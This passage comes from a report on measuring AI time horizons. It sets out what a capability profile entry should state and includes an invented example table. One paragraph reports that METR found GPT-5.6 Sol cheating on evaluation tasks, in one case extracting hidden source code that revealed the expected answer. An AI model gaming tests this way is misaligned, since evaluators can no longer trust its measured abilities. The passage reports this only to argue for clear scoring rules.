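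The features useful for a profile may cut across the familiar domains. They include whether a program can check the answer, whether the agent has to work through a screen, and how much it needs to know about earlier work. Software tasks differ in all three. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review's central question about METR's update was how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. A profile that split software by whether a program can check the result might predict success in a company better than one that split it by programming language.

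How a profile should be divided into domains also depends on its purpose. Software and cyber security horizons have been growing at similar rates, so someone planning a programming team could treat them as one domain. A government concerned about attacks would want them separate even if the horizons were identical, because success at cyberattacks does far more damage than success at programming. If a domain is kept whole despite large differences within it, its entry can report the range of success rates across kinds of work.

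### What a profile entry should state

A horizon is only useful in a profile if readers can see how someone arrived at it. These two invented entries continue the example:

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Model X with a command line, November 2026 | Model X with mouse and keyboard only, November 2026 |
| Task set | 200 tasks that a program scores, with cheating as failure | 100 desktop tasks that a program scores, with cheating as failure |
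| Source of human times | Contractors new to the code, with estimates above 8 hours | Annotators' estimates |
| 50% horizon (95% interval) | 16 h (8 to 32 h) | 20 min (9 to 45 min) |
| 80% horizon (95% interval) | 3.2 h (1.5 to 7 h) | 4 min (1 to 12 min) |
| Slope β | 0.6, measured | 0.6, assumed |
| Longest task tested | 30 h | 3 h |

The first line has to include the tools, since the same model's time horizon can be several times longer with a better scaffold. The date matters because developers change models and METR sometimes revises its estimates.

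Each entry should give the scoring rule along with the task set. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software suite in June and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An entry that gave only a horizon would not show how METR had scored such runs.

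Each entry should state whose times were used as the human baseline and how researchers combined them, because two entries may differ only in these conventions. According to METR, baseline conventions alone could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. For instance, taking the arithmetic mean of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in a separate appendix to METR's November update.

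The entry should state both the 50% and 80% horizons, because readers can't reliably calculate one from the other. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, but the forecasts in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* imply about a seventh for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The uncertainty intervals matter most for the strongest systems. METR finds that its results become more sensitive to analysis choices as the task suite saturates, so an interval that reflects only the choice of tasks omits some of that uncertainty.

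The entry should also state whether researchers measured or assumed the slope β. If the measured slope is below METR's cut-off of 0.25, the entry should report a percentage score and a human score on the same test instead of a horizon.

Comparing a horizon with the longest task tested shows how much of it is extrapolation. In the post, the consultant predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, but said METR was unlikely to measure one that long because no task in its suite took more than 30 hours.
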